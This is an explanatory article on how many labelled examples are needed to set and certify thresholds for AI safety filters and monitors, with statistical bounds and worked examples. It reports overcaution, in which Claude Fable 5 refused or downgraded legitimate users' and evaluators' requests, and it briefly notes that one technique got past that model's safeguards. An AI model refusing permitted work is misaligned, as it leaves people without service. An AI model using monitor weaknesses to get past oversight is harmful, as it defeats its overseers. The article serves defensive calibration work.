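# How many calibration examples a safety filter threshold needs

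## What a filter threshold is and how it is set

A safety filter, also called a guardrail or monitor, is a program that checks what goes into or comes out of an AI system for items that may be harmful. An item can be a user's request, a model's reply, a whole conversation or an action. For example, OpenAI runs a monitor for misaligned behaviour on all tool use in its external deployment of GPT-6 Astra, a model from September 2026. The filter gives each item a score, which is higher the more suspicious the item looks, and flags the item if its score exceeds a fixed cut-off called the threshold. The operator decides what happens after a flag. The system may refuse the request, stop a reply midway, or pass the item to a slower filter or a person.

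Operators set the threshold using examples that someone has already labelled harmless or harmful. The number they need depends on what they want to be able to claim about the filter's errors.

### Where the scores come from

Many filters are trained classifiers. Developers collect thousands of examples of safe and unsafe content, label them under a written policy, and train a model to tell the two apart. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that the classifier learns the policy from the labels, without ever receiving the policy.

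A language model can also act as a judge. The gpt-oss-safeguard models take a policy and a piece of content and return a verdict with reasoning, so a developer can change the policy without retraining the model. They need more computing power than classifiers, and OpenAI has found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can outperform them. In *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) note that deployed guardrails often return only a yes-or-no flag or a coarse severity level, which leaves no threshold to adjust. A developer can ask the judge for a probability, but the answers tend to use only a few distinct values. In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4 rate emails for phishing. It used only 11 distinct values, while a small classifier they trained for the same job produced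 1,176.

An activation probe is a small classifier whose input is the monitored model's activations, the intermediate numbers that the model computes as it processes text. Because the model already produces these numbers, a probe adds very little computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and Google DeepMind has put such probes into user-facing versions of Gemini. Some systems chain several kinds of classifier together. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Anthropic in which a probe screens every exchange and sends the suspicious ones to a second stage, where another probe and a trained classifier score them jointly.

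### False alarms and misses

The false alarm rate is the share of harmless items that the filter flags. The miss rate is the share of harmful items that it lets through. For a threshold t:

- false alarm rate = P(score > t, given that the item is harmless)
- miss rate = P(score ≤ t, given that the item is harmful)

Raising t can only lower the false alarm rate and raise the miss rate. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (Cognetti and Krishnamachari, 2026) reports both rates for a scoring model called Jev, placed in front of a small language model and tested on 720 harmful and 250 harmless benchmark prompts. With the threshold at 0.5, Jev blocked 24 of the harmless prompts (9.6%) and let 22 of the harmful ones through (3.1%). At 0.9, it blocked one harmless prompt (0.4%) and let 59 harmful ones through (8.2%). The harmless prompts came from a benchmark of questions that only sound dangerous,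 so false alarms would probably be rarer on ordinary traffic.

A constructed example, with invented numbers, makes the counting easier to follow. An operator has 460 labelled requests, 400 harmless and 60 harmful, none of which the filter saw in training. The targets are at most 1% false alarms and at most 5% misses. Five thresholds give these results:

| Threshold | Harmless requests flagged (of 400) | False alarm rate | Harmful requests missed (of 60) | Miss rate |
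|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 20 | 5.0% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.70 | 9 | 2.3% | 1 | 1.7% |
| 0.80 | 4 | 1.0% | 3 | 5.0% |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.3% | 8 | 13.3% |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0% | 15 | 25.0% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the filter exactly meets both targets. The miss rate depends only on the 60 harmful requests, and the false alarm rate only on the 400 harmless ones. Each harmful request accounts for 1.7 percentage points of the miss rate, so one more miss would have broken the target. Adding ten thousand harmless requests would not make the miss rate any less uncertain. The overall error rate, 7 in 460 or 1.5%, describes neither kind of error. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) also compute false alarms on safe text alone and missed detections on unsafe text alone.

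If an operator measures a filter's rates separately for harmful and harmless examples, the mix of the two need not match live traffic, where harmful requests may be one in many thousands. The operator can seek out harmful examples without distorting either rate, as long as the examples in each class resemble those in live traffic.

The mix of harmful and legitimate inputs does determine the workload. Bista and colleagues consider a security team that receives 50,000 emails a day, 1% of them phishing. A false alarm rate of 1% sends about 500 legitimate emails a day to analysts. A rate of 1.5% sends about 750, so underestimating the rate by half a percentage point is enough to give the team more emails than it can review.

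### Training, calibration and test sets

Developers divide labelled examples into three sets. They use the training set to teach the filter to score, the calibration set to set or certify the threshold, and the test set, untouched until the end, for a final check. They keep the calibration set out of training because a model may fit the quirks of its training examples, which makes its scores on them look better than its scores on new ones. Angelopoulos and Bates (2022) write in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* that examples the model has never seen give "an honest appraisal".

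In practice the jobs often overlap. Kramár and colleagues used one validation set both to pick the best of 100 training runs for each probe design and to choose the threshold. They minimised a weighted sum of error rates in which false alarms on ordinary prompts counted ten times as much as misses. They then reported errors on separate test sets, deliberately drawn from different kinds of traffic. Cunningham and colleagues used a cap for some of their earlier systems, setting the threshold so that the system refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. This caps the share of all conversations refused, which is close to the share of harmless conversations refused when almost all conversations are harmless.

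The number of examples needed for training is a poor guide to the number needed for calibration. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes on one to ten examples of the behaviour they wanted to detect, and found that adding many negative examples helped. Three harmful examples may be enough to build a probe, but they are far too few to measure its miss rate, because a probe that misses 30% of harmful items would still catch all three about a third of the time.

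The observed rate is the rate counted on a sample, such as 4 false alarms in 400. The true rate, which the operator cares about, is the rate over the whole population the sample came from, and it can't be observed directly. It applies only to that population. For example, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's earlier work on such filters, reports false alarms on 1.50% of the chemistry questions in one exam benchmark and on 26.05% of those in a harder one.

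### Why the observed rate flatters

If the operator fixes a threshold before looking at the calibration set, the observed rate may be too high or too low, but it is right on average. It is no longer right on average once the operator uses the same examples to pick the threshold.

The operator in the constructed example might want the lowest threshold that keeps observed false alarms within 1%. They start at the top of the scale, lower the threshold past the four highest harmless scores, and stop at the fifth. The 400 harmless scores divide the scale into 401 gaps. If there are no ties, a new harmless request from the same source is equally likely to fall into any gap, and five of the gaps lie above the threshold. Its chance of a false alarm is therefore 5 in 401, or 1.25%, although the observed rate on the calibration set is 1%. If the requests are independent, the threshold's true false-alarm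 rate will exceed 1% for about 63% of such calibration sets. Similarly, raising the threshold until it misses exactly 3 of 60 harmful requests gives an average miss rate of 4 in 61, or 6.6%, against an observed 5%. The bias is larger for misses because there are fewer harmful requests.

Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) measured this effect on real medical data in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*. They treated 44,503 people from 100 studies as a complete population and drew 1,000 random samples at each of four sizes. They picked the cut-off that looked best in each sample and compared its apparent accuracy with the accuracy of the population's best cut-off in the full population. The samples overstated the share of depressed people the questionnaire caught by 6.4 percentage points at a sample size of 100, 4.9 at 200, 2.2 at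 500 and 1.8 at 1,000. One person in ten had major depression, so a sample of 500 held about 50 cases, close to the 60 harmful requests here. Accuracy on people without depression, who were far more numerous, stayed within a percentage point of the population value. Their rule balanced missed cases against false alarms instead of capping one of them, so the exact sizes of these errors may not carry over to safety filters.

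Cognetti and Krishnamachari had this problem with Jev. They call their best thresholds exploratory because they chose and scored them on the same 970 prompts. When they split the data, a threshold chosen to keep refusals of harmless prompts to at most 10% led to 14.0% on the held-out part. With only 250 harmless prompts to divide, chance could explain much of that gap. Trying many thresholds or filters on one set makes the bias larger unless the statistics account for the search.

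### The other meaning of calibration

In machine learning, "calibration" more often means making scores behave like probabilities. A filter is calibrated in this sense if, among items that score 0.8, about 80% are harmful. Two standard tools are temperature scaling, which rescales all the scores with a single parameter, and isotonic regression, which maps scores to probabilities with a step function that never decreases. Here, the calibration set is used for a different task, setting the threshold.

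A filter's error rate cannbe known from its scores alone, even if they are accurate probabilities. The chance that an item scoring 0.8 is harmful depends on how common harmful items are, whereas the false alarm rate depends on how many harmless items score above the threshold. There is also no special reason to set the threshold at 0.5. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test of safeguard models in Southeast Asian languages, found that two widely used models, ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 3, had their best F1 scores at thresholds near 0.1. F1 measures how well a filter catches harmful items without flagging harmless ones.

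Rescaling also keeps the scores in the same order, or at most merges neighbouring ones, so it often doesn't change which items a filter flags. Bista and colleagues aimed for 1% false alarms on phishing emails. With Claude's scores, the raw threshold gave 4.0% on test data, and the rate was the same after temperature scaling or isotonic regression. A threshold based on ranks in a separate set of 2,000 legitimate emails gave 0.8%, but the miss rate rose from 6.2% to 12.5%. The overshoot is too large to be selection bias, since the validation set held 1,705 legitimate emails. Ties are a more likely cause. With only 11 possible scores, a cut-off meant for the top 1% can land on a value that many legitimate emails share, and the filter then flags all of them.

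### Enough for what?

"Enough examples" can mean enough to support any guarantee at all. With too few, even a perfect result is weak evidence. For example, a filter that misses 10% of harmful requests still has a 12% chance of catching all 20 in a test of 20. The right course in such cases is to abstain, which means returning no threshold. Gao (2026) abstained in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* when calibrating a monitor for web-browsing agents. The monitor ranked unsafe cases above safe ones 87% of the time, but the 23 independent safe cases available for calibration could not support even a 10% limit on false alarms.

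Having enough examples can also mean having enough for a good filter to be likely to pass. With 60 harmful requests, a filter must miss none of them to show with 95% confidence that its miss rate is at most 5%. A filter with a true miss rate of 2% meets that target but has only a 30% chance of missing none, so the operator would wrongly reject it about 70% of the time. Testing on more harmful examples reduces this risk because a larger set leaves room for a few misses.

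Finally, it can mean enough that the threshold is not needlessly conservative. Methods that guarantee an error rate leave a margin for chance variation in the calibration set, and the margin is wider when the set is small. For a limit on false alarms, that margin raises the threshold and lets more harmful items through. Bista and colleagues measured this effect for their trained email classifier, again with a 1% target. With 100 legitimate emails for calibration, the miss rate averaged 1.2% and varied by about as much from one sample to the next. With 500 it averaged 0.6%, and with 1,000 it averaged 0.5% and hardly varied. They recommend at least 1,000. The margin had little effect on their classifier because it separated the two kinds of email almost perfectly. The same margin will let more through where harmful and harmless scores overlap more, and extra calibration examples cannot reduce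 that overlap. Using the same calibration methods throughout, Schirmer and colleagues caught nearly all harmful outputs on a dataset for which the scoring model had specific training, but fewer than 80% on red-teaming conversations that they scored with the general-purpose Llama Guard.

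## Choosing which error to bound, over what unit, and how surely

The number of examples an operator needs depends on the claim the examples must support. The operator should therefore fix the wording of the claim first, which also removes the temptation to pick the version the data favour.

### Which error to bound

False alarms and misses both do harm, and Anthropic has had to deal with both in Claude Fable 5, a model it released in 2026. Anthropic runs classifiers on every request to the model, and a less capable model may answer flagged requests, so a false alarm can leave a legitimate user with a worse answer. Outside testers were affected more seriously. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, several organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to the weaker model. By August, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic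 loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the company had cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring work such as virology. Misses also had serious consequences for Anthropic. One technique for getting past the safeguards prompted US export controls, and Anthropic brought the model back with a new classifier that stops that technique in over 99% of cases, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*.

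Limiting one error does not limit the other. A filter that never flags anything has a false alarm rate of zero, as Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues point out in *E-valuator* (2025), but it misses every harmful item. When an operator caps false alarms, the miss rate depends on how well the filter separates harmful items from harmless ones. Bista and colleagues held their trained email classifier, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o to the same 1% limit on false alarms. All three stayed within it on test data, but the trained classifier missed 0.5% of the phishing and spam, Claude Sonnet 4 missed 12.5%, and GPT-4o missed 43.6%.

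Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) describe a similar case in *CURA*. Their monitor watches an AI agent operate a desktop computer and raises an alarm when a run seems to be failing. With a 10% limit on false alarms, the monitor flagged 6.6% of successful runs but caught only 42.3% of failed ones. Doubling the limit to 20% raised the share caught to 56%. They state that their certificate covers only false alarms.

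Operators often choose to bound false alarms because harmless examples are easy to collect. Kumar and colleagues, for example, needed only successful runs to set their threshold. Bounding false alarms is reasonable if a person or another safeguard will catch much of what the filter misses. If a single miss could do serious harm, the operator should bound the miss rate, even though harmful examples are harder to find. Schirmer and colleagues show that the same methods work for either error. The operator takes the lowest threshold that meets a limit on false alarms, to catch as much as possible, or the highest that meets a limit on misses, to flag as little as possible. Either way, they should still measure the other error at the chosen threshold and report it.

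### Base rates and workload

A sensible target rate depends on how much traffic the filter sees and how little of it is harmful. At 50,000 emails a day, 1% of them phishing, the security team in Bista and colleagues' example has about 500 legitimate emails flagged daily at a 1% false alarm rate. Its filter catches 90% of the phishing, or 450 emails, so a little under half of all flags are right. If phishing becomes rarer while both error rates stay the same, the filter still flags about as many legitimate emails but far fewer phishing ones:

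| Phishing as a share of all emails | Phishing emails flagged per day | Legitimate emails flagged per day | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4,500 | 450 | 91% |
| 1% | 450 | 495 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 45 | 500 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 4.5 | 500 | 0.9% |

If a share h of traffic is harmful, the false alarm rate is a and the miss rate is b, then the share of flags that are correct is h(1 − b) / [h(1 − b) + (1 − h)a]. When h is far smaller than a, nearly every flag is a false alarm, even if the filter catches every harmful item.

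An operator can run this calculation backwards to find a target. A team with time to review 200 false alarms a day, out of 49,500 legitimate emails, needs a false alarm rate of at most 0.4%. At this scale, even small reductions in the rate matter. In a simulation with 2% phishing, Bista and colleagues lowered their trained classifier's false alarm rate from about 0.8% to 0.6%. This avoided 25 reviews per 10,000 emails and raised the share of flagged emails that were phishing from 71% to 78%.

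The right target also depends on what happens after a flag. A 1% false alarm rate may be tolerable if a flag only sends the request to a slower filter, but far too high if it closes the user's account.

### The unit

A 1% false alarm rate is incomplete until the operator specifies the unit, such as messages or conversations. A filter that scores every message in a conversation has many chances to raise a false alarm, and one may be enough to interrupt the user.

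Suppose a harmless conversation has m messages, and the filter flags each with probability p. The conversation escapes a false alarm only if all m messages do. If the flags are independent, this happens with probability (1 − p)^m, so the false alarm rate per conversation is

1 − (1 − p)^m.

With p = 5% and m = 10, it is 1 − 0.95^10, or 40.1%. The rate climbs quickly with the number of chances:

| Chances to raise an alarm | Rate per conversation, p = 1% | Rate per conversation, p = 5% |
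|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 22.6% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 40.1% |
| 20 | 18.2% | 64.2% |

Messages in one conversation are rarely independent, since they tend to share a topic and a writer. According to Gao, the rate per conversation lies between p and the smaller of 1 and mp, however the messages depend on each other. The rate equals p if every conversation has either all of its messages flagged or none, and it reaches mp if no conversation has more than one flag. With p = 5% and m = 10, the range is 5% to 50%. More data on single messages can't narrow this range, because the rate depends on how flags cluster within conversations.

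The same arithmetic applies to published figures. Anthropic reported in its launch text for Fable 5 that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback to the weaker model (quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*). If exactly 5% of sessions did involve a fallback, and every session had ten requests, the share of requests flagged could be anywhere from 0.5% to 5%. Neither the share of sessions nor the share of requests would be a false alarm rate, since some of the flagged sessions were presumably harmful.

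The unit should be whatever an error affects. If the filter refuses single requests and the user can carry on, the unit is the request. If an alarm stops an agent, the unit is the whole task. If an analyst reads the full conversation after any flag, the unit is the conversation. Kumar and colleagues count false alarms per agent run. Their runs averaged about 19 actions, so a monitor with a 1% false alarm rate per action would interrupt about 17% of successful runs of that length if false alarms were independent across actions.

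To calibrate for a unit such as a conversation, the operator scores every message in each harmless calibration conversation, keeps only the highest score, and sets the threshold on these maxima as if they were scores of single items. This works because a conversation raises an alarm at threshold t exactly when its highest score exceeds t. A conversation with scores of 0.12, 0.40 and 0.31 counts as one example with a score of 0.40. Sadhuka and colleagues use this method for agent runs of varying length. The method requires no assumption about how scores within a unit depend on one another, because each unit contributes only one number.

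Using whole conversations as the unit makes n smaller, because 400 harmless messages from 40 conversations make only 40 calibration examples. The calibration conversations also have to be about as long as the live ones, because a longer conversation has more chances to produce a high score.

For misses, extra messages can only help, because a harmful conversation gets through only if its highest score is at or below the threshold. But an alarm may come too late, so an operator who needs to prevent the harm should use the highest score from before the harmful step and ignore anything after it.

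In the constructed example, the 460 requests come from separate conversations and each is its own unit.

### How sure the guarantee is

An operator who sets a threshold from a calibration set gets a different threshold from each set they might have drawn. Let T be the chosen threshold and R(T) its true error rate, either for false alarms or for misses. Both depend on the luck of the draw. Schirmer and colleagues set out two ways to limit R(T):

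- Average guarantee: E[R(T)] ≤ α
- High-confidence guarantee: P(R(T) ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ

The average E and the probability P are both taken over the calibration sets that might have been drawn.

These guarantees differ for an operator who calibrates once and then deploys. Suppose half of all possible calibration sets lead to a threshold with a true false alarm rate of 0.2%, and the other half to one with a rate of 1.8%. The average is 1%, so the average guarantee holds at α = 1%. But the operator uses only one threshold, and there is a 50% chance that its true rate is 1.8%. More traffic won't bring that rate closer to 1%, because the same threshold applies to every new request. With 400 harmless calibration requests, the usual method for an average guarantee of 1% leaves the true rate above 1% for about 43% of calibration sets.

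The high-confidence guarantee applies to the single threshold in use. With α = 1% and δ = 5%, at most one calibration set in 20 leads to a threshold whose true false alarm rate is above 1%. The operator can't tell whether their set is one of these, and if it is, the guarantee doesn't limit how far above 1% the rate can be.

Each guarantee implies a weaker version of the other. Sadhuka and colleagues note that a high-confidence guarantee implies an average one at α + δ, since the error rate is at most α when the bound holds and at most 100% when it fails. For α = 1% and δ = 5%, this only guarantees an average error rate of at most 6%. Conversely, if the average is at most 1%, the true rate can reach 5% for at most one calibration set in five, because a larger share would push the average above 1%.

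The average guarantee suits an operator who calibrates many times on fresh data, for example with a separate threshold for each of 200 customers. Some thresholds will overshoot and others will undershoot, but the operator experiences the average across customers. The high-confidence guarantee is better for a single filter that will run for months on one threshold, though it leads to a more cautious threshold and usually needs more examples. Schirmer and colleagues recommend it where a single violation would be serious and there are enough calibration examples.

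### Two targets at once

The operator in the constructed example wants to limit both false alarms and misses. If each guarantee fails with probability at most 5%, the chance that at least one fails is at most 5% + 5% = 10%, so both hold with at least 90% confidence. This argument, called the union bound, works even if the two failures are related. Here the harmless and harmful requests are sampled independently, which raises the figure only to 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25%.

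For 95% confidence in both, the operator could allow each guarantee a 2.5% failure probability. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) does the same for K statements, allowing each δ/K. The split can also be unequal, with a larger share for the error with fewer examples. But 60 harmful requests are too few for an equal split. A filter with a true miss rate of 5% has a 4.6% chance of catching all 60, so even a perfect result can't bring the failure probability for misses down to 2.5%.

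Both guarantees also have to hold at the same threshold, and such a threshold may not exist. At 0.80, the constructed filter's observed rates only just meet the two targets. With any margin for chance, the threshold would have to be above 0.80 to limit false alarms and below 0.80 to limit misses. Rava and Gang (2026), in *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions*, found a severe conflict of this kind in COMPAS, a dataset used to predict whether criminal defendants will reoffend. When a standard method was set to limit one error to 25%, it usually kept that error below the limit, but the other error was typically well above 25%. When the two groups' scores overlap heavily, even someone who knew both distributions exactly might be unable to meet both limits.

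One solution is to use both thresholds. The filter flags items above the upper one, passes items at or below the lower one, and leaves the rest for a person or a slower filter to judge. *Classification with Abstention Under Class-Conditional Error Constraints* (2026) limits both errors and tries to keep the undecided group as small as possible. Rava and Gang do the same, but they count errors only among the items that receive a decision. If a filter passes 4 of 100 harmful items, flags 36 and leaves 60 undecided, it misses 4% of all harmful items but 10% of those it decided. Their stricter measure prevents a filter from looking accurate merely because it seldom decides.

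A complete guarantee therefore names the error, the target, the unit, the population, the calibration set and the confidence. To claim both targets for a single threshold, the operator in the constructed example would have to be able to support this sentence, and should otherwise abstain:

"With at least 90% confidence over the draw of 400 harmless and 60 harmful calibration requests, this threshold both flags at most 1% of harmless requests and misses at most 5% of harmful ones. These rates count each request separately and apply to traffic from the same source as the calibration set."

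## What a count of errors proves about a fixed threshold

The operator has to show how high the filter's true error rates could be, given the errors counted on the calibration set. This is simplest when someone fixed the threshold before seeing that set, as with a vendor's default or a value chosen on other examples. *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (Langford, 2005) describes such a test as a game in which a learner commits to a classifier before seeing any test examples. An operator who picks the threshold after looking at the calibration examples breaks that rule and needs a different method.

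Suppose the filter in the constructed example came with its threshold already set at 0.80. It missed 3 of the 60 harmful requests and flagged 4 of the 400 harmless ones. The observed rates equal the targets, but the true rates could easily be higher.

### From a count to a bound

If the true miss rate is p and the requests are independent, the number of misses K among n harmful requests follows the binomial distribution:

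P(K = j) = C(n, j) · p^j · (1 − p)^(n − j)

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose which j requests the filter misses. Adding up the terms from j = 0 to j = k gives the chance of k misses or fewer. For 3 misses in 60, the operator can try out different values of p:

| True miss rate | Chance of 3 or fewer misses in 60 |
|---|---|
| 5% | 65% |
| 10% | 14% |
| 12.4% | 5% |
| 15% | 1.5% |

A filter that misses 10% of harmful requests would make this few errors about one time in seven, so the operator can't rule out a miss rate of 10%. A filter that misses 15% would do so only 1.5% of the time. The upper confidence bound is the largest true miss rate at which the probability of this few errors is at least δ. For δ = 5%, the bound is 12.4%.

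This is the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound, often called exact because it uses the binomial distribution rather than an approximation. Clopper and Pearson (1934), in *The use of confidence or fiducial limits*, gave limits on both sides of the true rate, with charts for reading them and for planning sample sizes. Uddin, Khider and Bauer (2026), in *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, write the upper limit as the 1 − δ quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k. Software now computes this directly. In a spreadsheet, BETA.INV(0.95, 4, 57) returns the bound for 3 misses in 60. Jawad and colleagues use the same formula to bound the rate at which their guardrails miss attacks.

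Whatever the true rate p is, the bound falls below it with probability less than δ. Let c be the largest count such that the probability of c or fewer errors is below δ when the true rate is p. The bound falls below p only if the operator counts c or fewer errors. If no such c exists, the bound never falls below p. The argument applies to any filter and any distribution of scores, but it requires independent examples from the population that the claim covers.

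The next table gives the 95% bounds for all five thresholds in the constructed example. Each row is valid if the operator fixed that threshold, and no other, in advance.

| Threshold | False alarms (of 400) | Bound on false alarm rate | Misses (of 60) | Bound on miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 20 | 7.2% | 0 | 4.9% |
| 0.70 | 9 | 3.9% | 1 | 7.7% |
| 0.80 | 4 | 2.3% | 3 | 12.4% |
| 0.90 | 1 | 1.2% | 8 | 22.8% |
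| 0.95 | 0 | 0.7% | 15 | 35.9% |

Only the 0.95 threshold supports the claim of at most 1% false alarms. At 0.90 there was one false alarm in 400, which is too many to certify 1%. Only the 0.50 threshold supports the claim of at most 5% misses. No threshold supports both claims, so the operator can't make them together.

The ratio of the bound to the observed rate depends mostly on the number of errors counted. With 3 or 4 errors, the bound is roughly two and a half times the observed rate, even though one sample has 60 requests and the other has 400. With 20 errors, the bound is about 1.4 times the observed rate.

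### No errors at all

If the filter makes no errors, only one term of the sum remains, and the chance of that result is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to δ gives the bound 1 − δ^(1/n). To certify a target α, the operator needs (1 − α)^n ≤ δ, or

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α).

For α = 5% and δ = 5%, this is −2.996 / −0.0513 = 58.4, so the operator needs 59 examples. For a target of 1%, the operator needs 299.

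When α is small, ln(1 − α) is close to −α, and −ln 0.05 is close to 3, so the 95% bound after n examples without an error is about 3/n. This approximation, known as the rule of three, is slightly conservative. It gives 5.0% for 60 examples, against an exact 4.9%, and 10% for 30, against 9.5%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, for series of more than 30 patients, and credited the formula to Hanley. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) likewise treats a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand as the seminal discussion of why zero observed events do not mean zero risk.

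Whether a test with no errors is good enough depends on the maximum error rate allowed. In *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), an AI evaluation tool raised no false signals on 20 components, which puts an upper bound of 13.9% on its false-signal rate. This met the 20% tolerance set beforehand, but would fall far short of certifying a rate of 5%.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the calculation to tests that try to make a model produce harmful output. If a model produces none on AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 prompts for such tests, the calculation bounds its rate of harmful output at 0.57%. The result is strong evidence against a rate of 1% but very weak evidence against 0.1%, since a model with a 0.1% rate would produce no harmful output on the 520 prompts 59% of the time. The same limits apply to a filter that catches all 520 harmful prompts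 in a test.

### How many examples for a few errors

Each error the operator wants to allow for raises the number of examples needed. These are the smallest numbers that certify each target with 95% confidence:

| Target rate | No errors | 1 error | 2 errors | 3 errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 | 76 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 | 153 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 | 773 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 | 7,752 |

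The columns extend the rule of three. For small targets, the bound is about 4.7/n after one error, 6.3/n after two and 7.8/n after three. These bounds apply to one class at a time and assume independent examples. Many variants of a few original problems give less information than the same number of separate problems, as *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) shows for benchmark scores.

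Meeting a stricter target requires far more additional examples than raising the confidence does. Lowering the target from 1% to 0.1% multiplies the number of examples needed by ten. For a 5% target, the number needed if there are no errors rises from 45 at 90% confidence to 59 at 95%, 90 at 99%, and 135 at 99.9%.

The operator in the constructed example can therefore work out in advance the most that the data could prove. To have 95% confidence in both claims together, with the 5% failure probability split equally between them, the operator would need 72 harmful and 368 harmless requests with no errors. The set has 12 too few harmful requests for this.

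The operator also has to choose n before starting. Suppose they test 59 harmful requests, find one miss, and label 34 more in the hope of passing with one miss in 93. A filter with a true miss rate just above 5% has a 4.8% chance of passing the first test and a further 2.6% chance of passing on the second attempt. The total of about 7.5% is above the 5% the operator meant to allow, and each further extension would add to it. An operator who wants a second look can plan for it, for example by allowing each look a failure probability of 2.5%.

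### Why the usual error bars fail

Many reports of error rates use a normal approximation instead. Its one-sided 95% upper limit is

r + 1.645 · √(r(1 − r)/n),

where r is the observed rate. If r is zero, the square root is zero too, and the upper limit is 0% after any number of examples, even one. MIT's *Confidence Intervals for the binomial parameter p* (2015), a set of course notes, points out that the probability of covering the true rate therefore falls towards zero as the true rate does.

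The approximation also gives too low an upper limit after one error. For 1 miss in 60, it gives 4.4%, below the 5% target, while the exact upper limit is 7.7%. An operator who relied on the approximation would pass any filter with at most one miss in 60. A filter with a true miss rate just above 5% would pass 19% of the time, nearly four times the failure probability the operator had accepted.

Collecting more examples doesn't always make the ordinary two-sided 95% interval more reliable. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated how often this interval contains a true rate of 0.5%. The share rises slowly to 94.5% at 591 examples, then drops to 79.2% at 592. When a sample has one error, the interval just reaches 0.5% at 591 examples but falls just short at 592. About 15% of samples have exactly one error, and at 592 all of their intervals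 miss the true rate. The share recovers as the sample grows but drops again to 85.2% at 954.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports similar problems in tests of language models. The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal approximation for large samples. On a tool-use benchmark with only 20 questions, some of the normal intervals had zero width and others extended below 0% or above 100%. In simulations with 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. The simulated accuracies were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, so the shortfall is likely to be larger for safety filters, which operate near the ends of that range, where the approximation is worst.

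### Alternatives to the exact bound

Bowyer and colleagues prefer Wilson or Bayesian intervals as the replacement, because Clopper–Pearson intervals tend to be wider than necessary. Brown and colleagues also recommend the Wilson interval for small samples, along with a Bayesian interval based on a different prior. Both groups mainly want coverage close to 95%, whereas an operator certifying a filter wants coverage of at least 95%. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) notes that some regulators insist on exact intervals for this reason.

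The Wilson method also uses a normal approximation, but it calculates the spread at the candidate true rate rather than the observed one, so the interval doesn't shrink to zero width when there are no errors. With a one-sided 95% limit, 52 clean examples would be enough to certify a 5% target, instead of 59. A filter with a true miss rate just above 5% would pass that test 6.9% of the time, which exceeds the agreed failure probability of 5% by nearly two percentage points.

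A Bayesian bound starts from a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each error rate seemed before the test. Bowyer and colleagues use a uniform prior, which treats all rates from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. With this prior, the bound after k errors in n examples equals the Clopper–Pearson bound for k errors in n + 1 examples, so it saves exactly one example. A prior that favoured low rates would save more, but the certificate would then depend partly on the operator's opinion of the filter.

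Much of the criticism of Clopper–Pearson also concerns two-sided intervals. A two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, but when the true rate is near zero, only the upper end is likely to fail. A one-sided 95% bound allows the full 5% at the upper end. After 0 misses in 60, the two-sided interval extends to 6.0% and the one-sided bound is 4.9%, so an operator who uses a statistical package's two-sided default could reject a filter that would pass under the one-sided bound.

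The operator should choose the one-sided bound before seeing the data. In an example from the MIT notes, someone computes two-sided 99% intervals for 20 trials but switches to a one-sided bound whenever there are no successes. The switch lowers the upper limit from 23.3% to 20.6%, and for some true rates the coverage of the whole procedure falls to about 98.7%.

The exact method is still stricter than the 5% limit requires, because errors come in whole numbers. With 400 harmless requests and a 1% target, a filter passes only if it raises no false alarms. A filter with a true false-alarm rate just above 1% would pass 1.8% of the time, well below the limit. Allowing one false alarm would raise that to 9.0%, which exceeds it.

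Hoeffding's inequality gives a simpler and much looser bound:

true rate ≤ observed rate + √(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

The added margin is the same whatever the observed rate. It has to be wide enough for a rate near 50%, where random variation is greatest, so it is far too wide for a rate near zero. With no errors, the operator needs n ≥ ln(1/δ) / (2α²), which grows with the square of 1/α. The exact number grows only in proportion to 1/α. This table compares the examples needed to certify each target at a nominal 95% confidence after no errors:

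| Method | 10% | 5% | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clopper–Pearson | 29 | 59 | 299 | 2,995 |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 28 | 58 | 298 | 2,994 |
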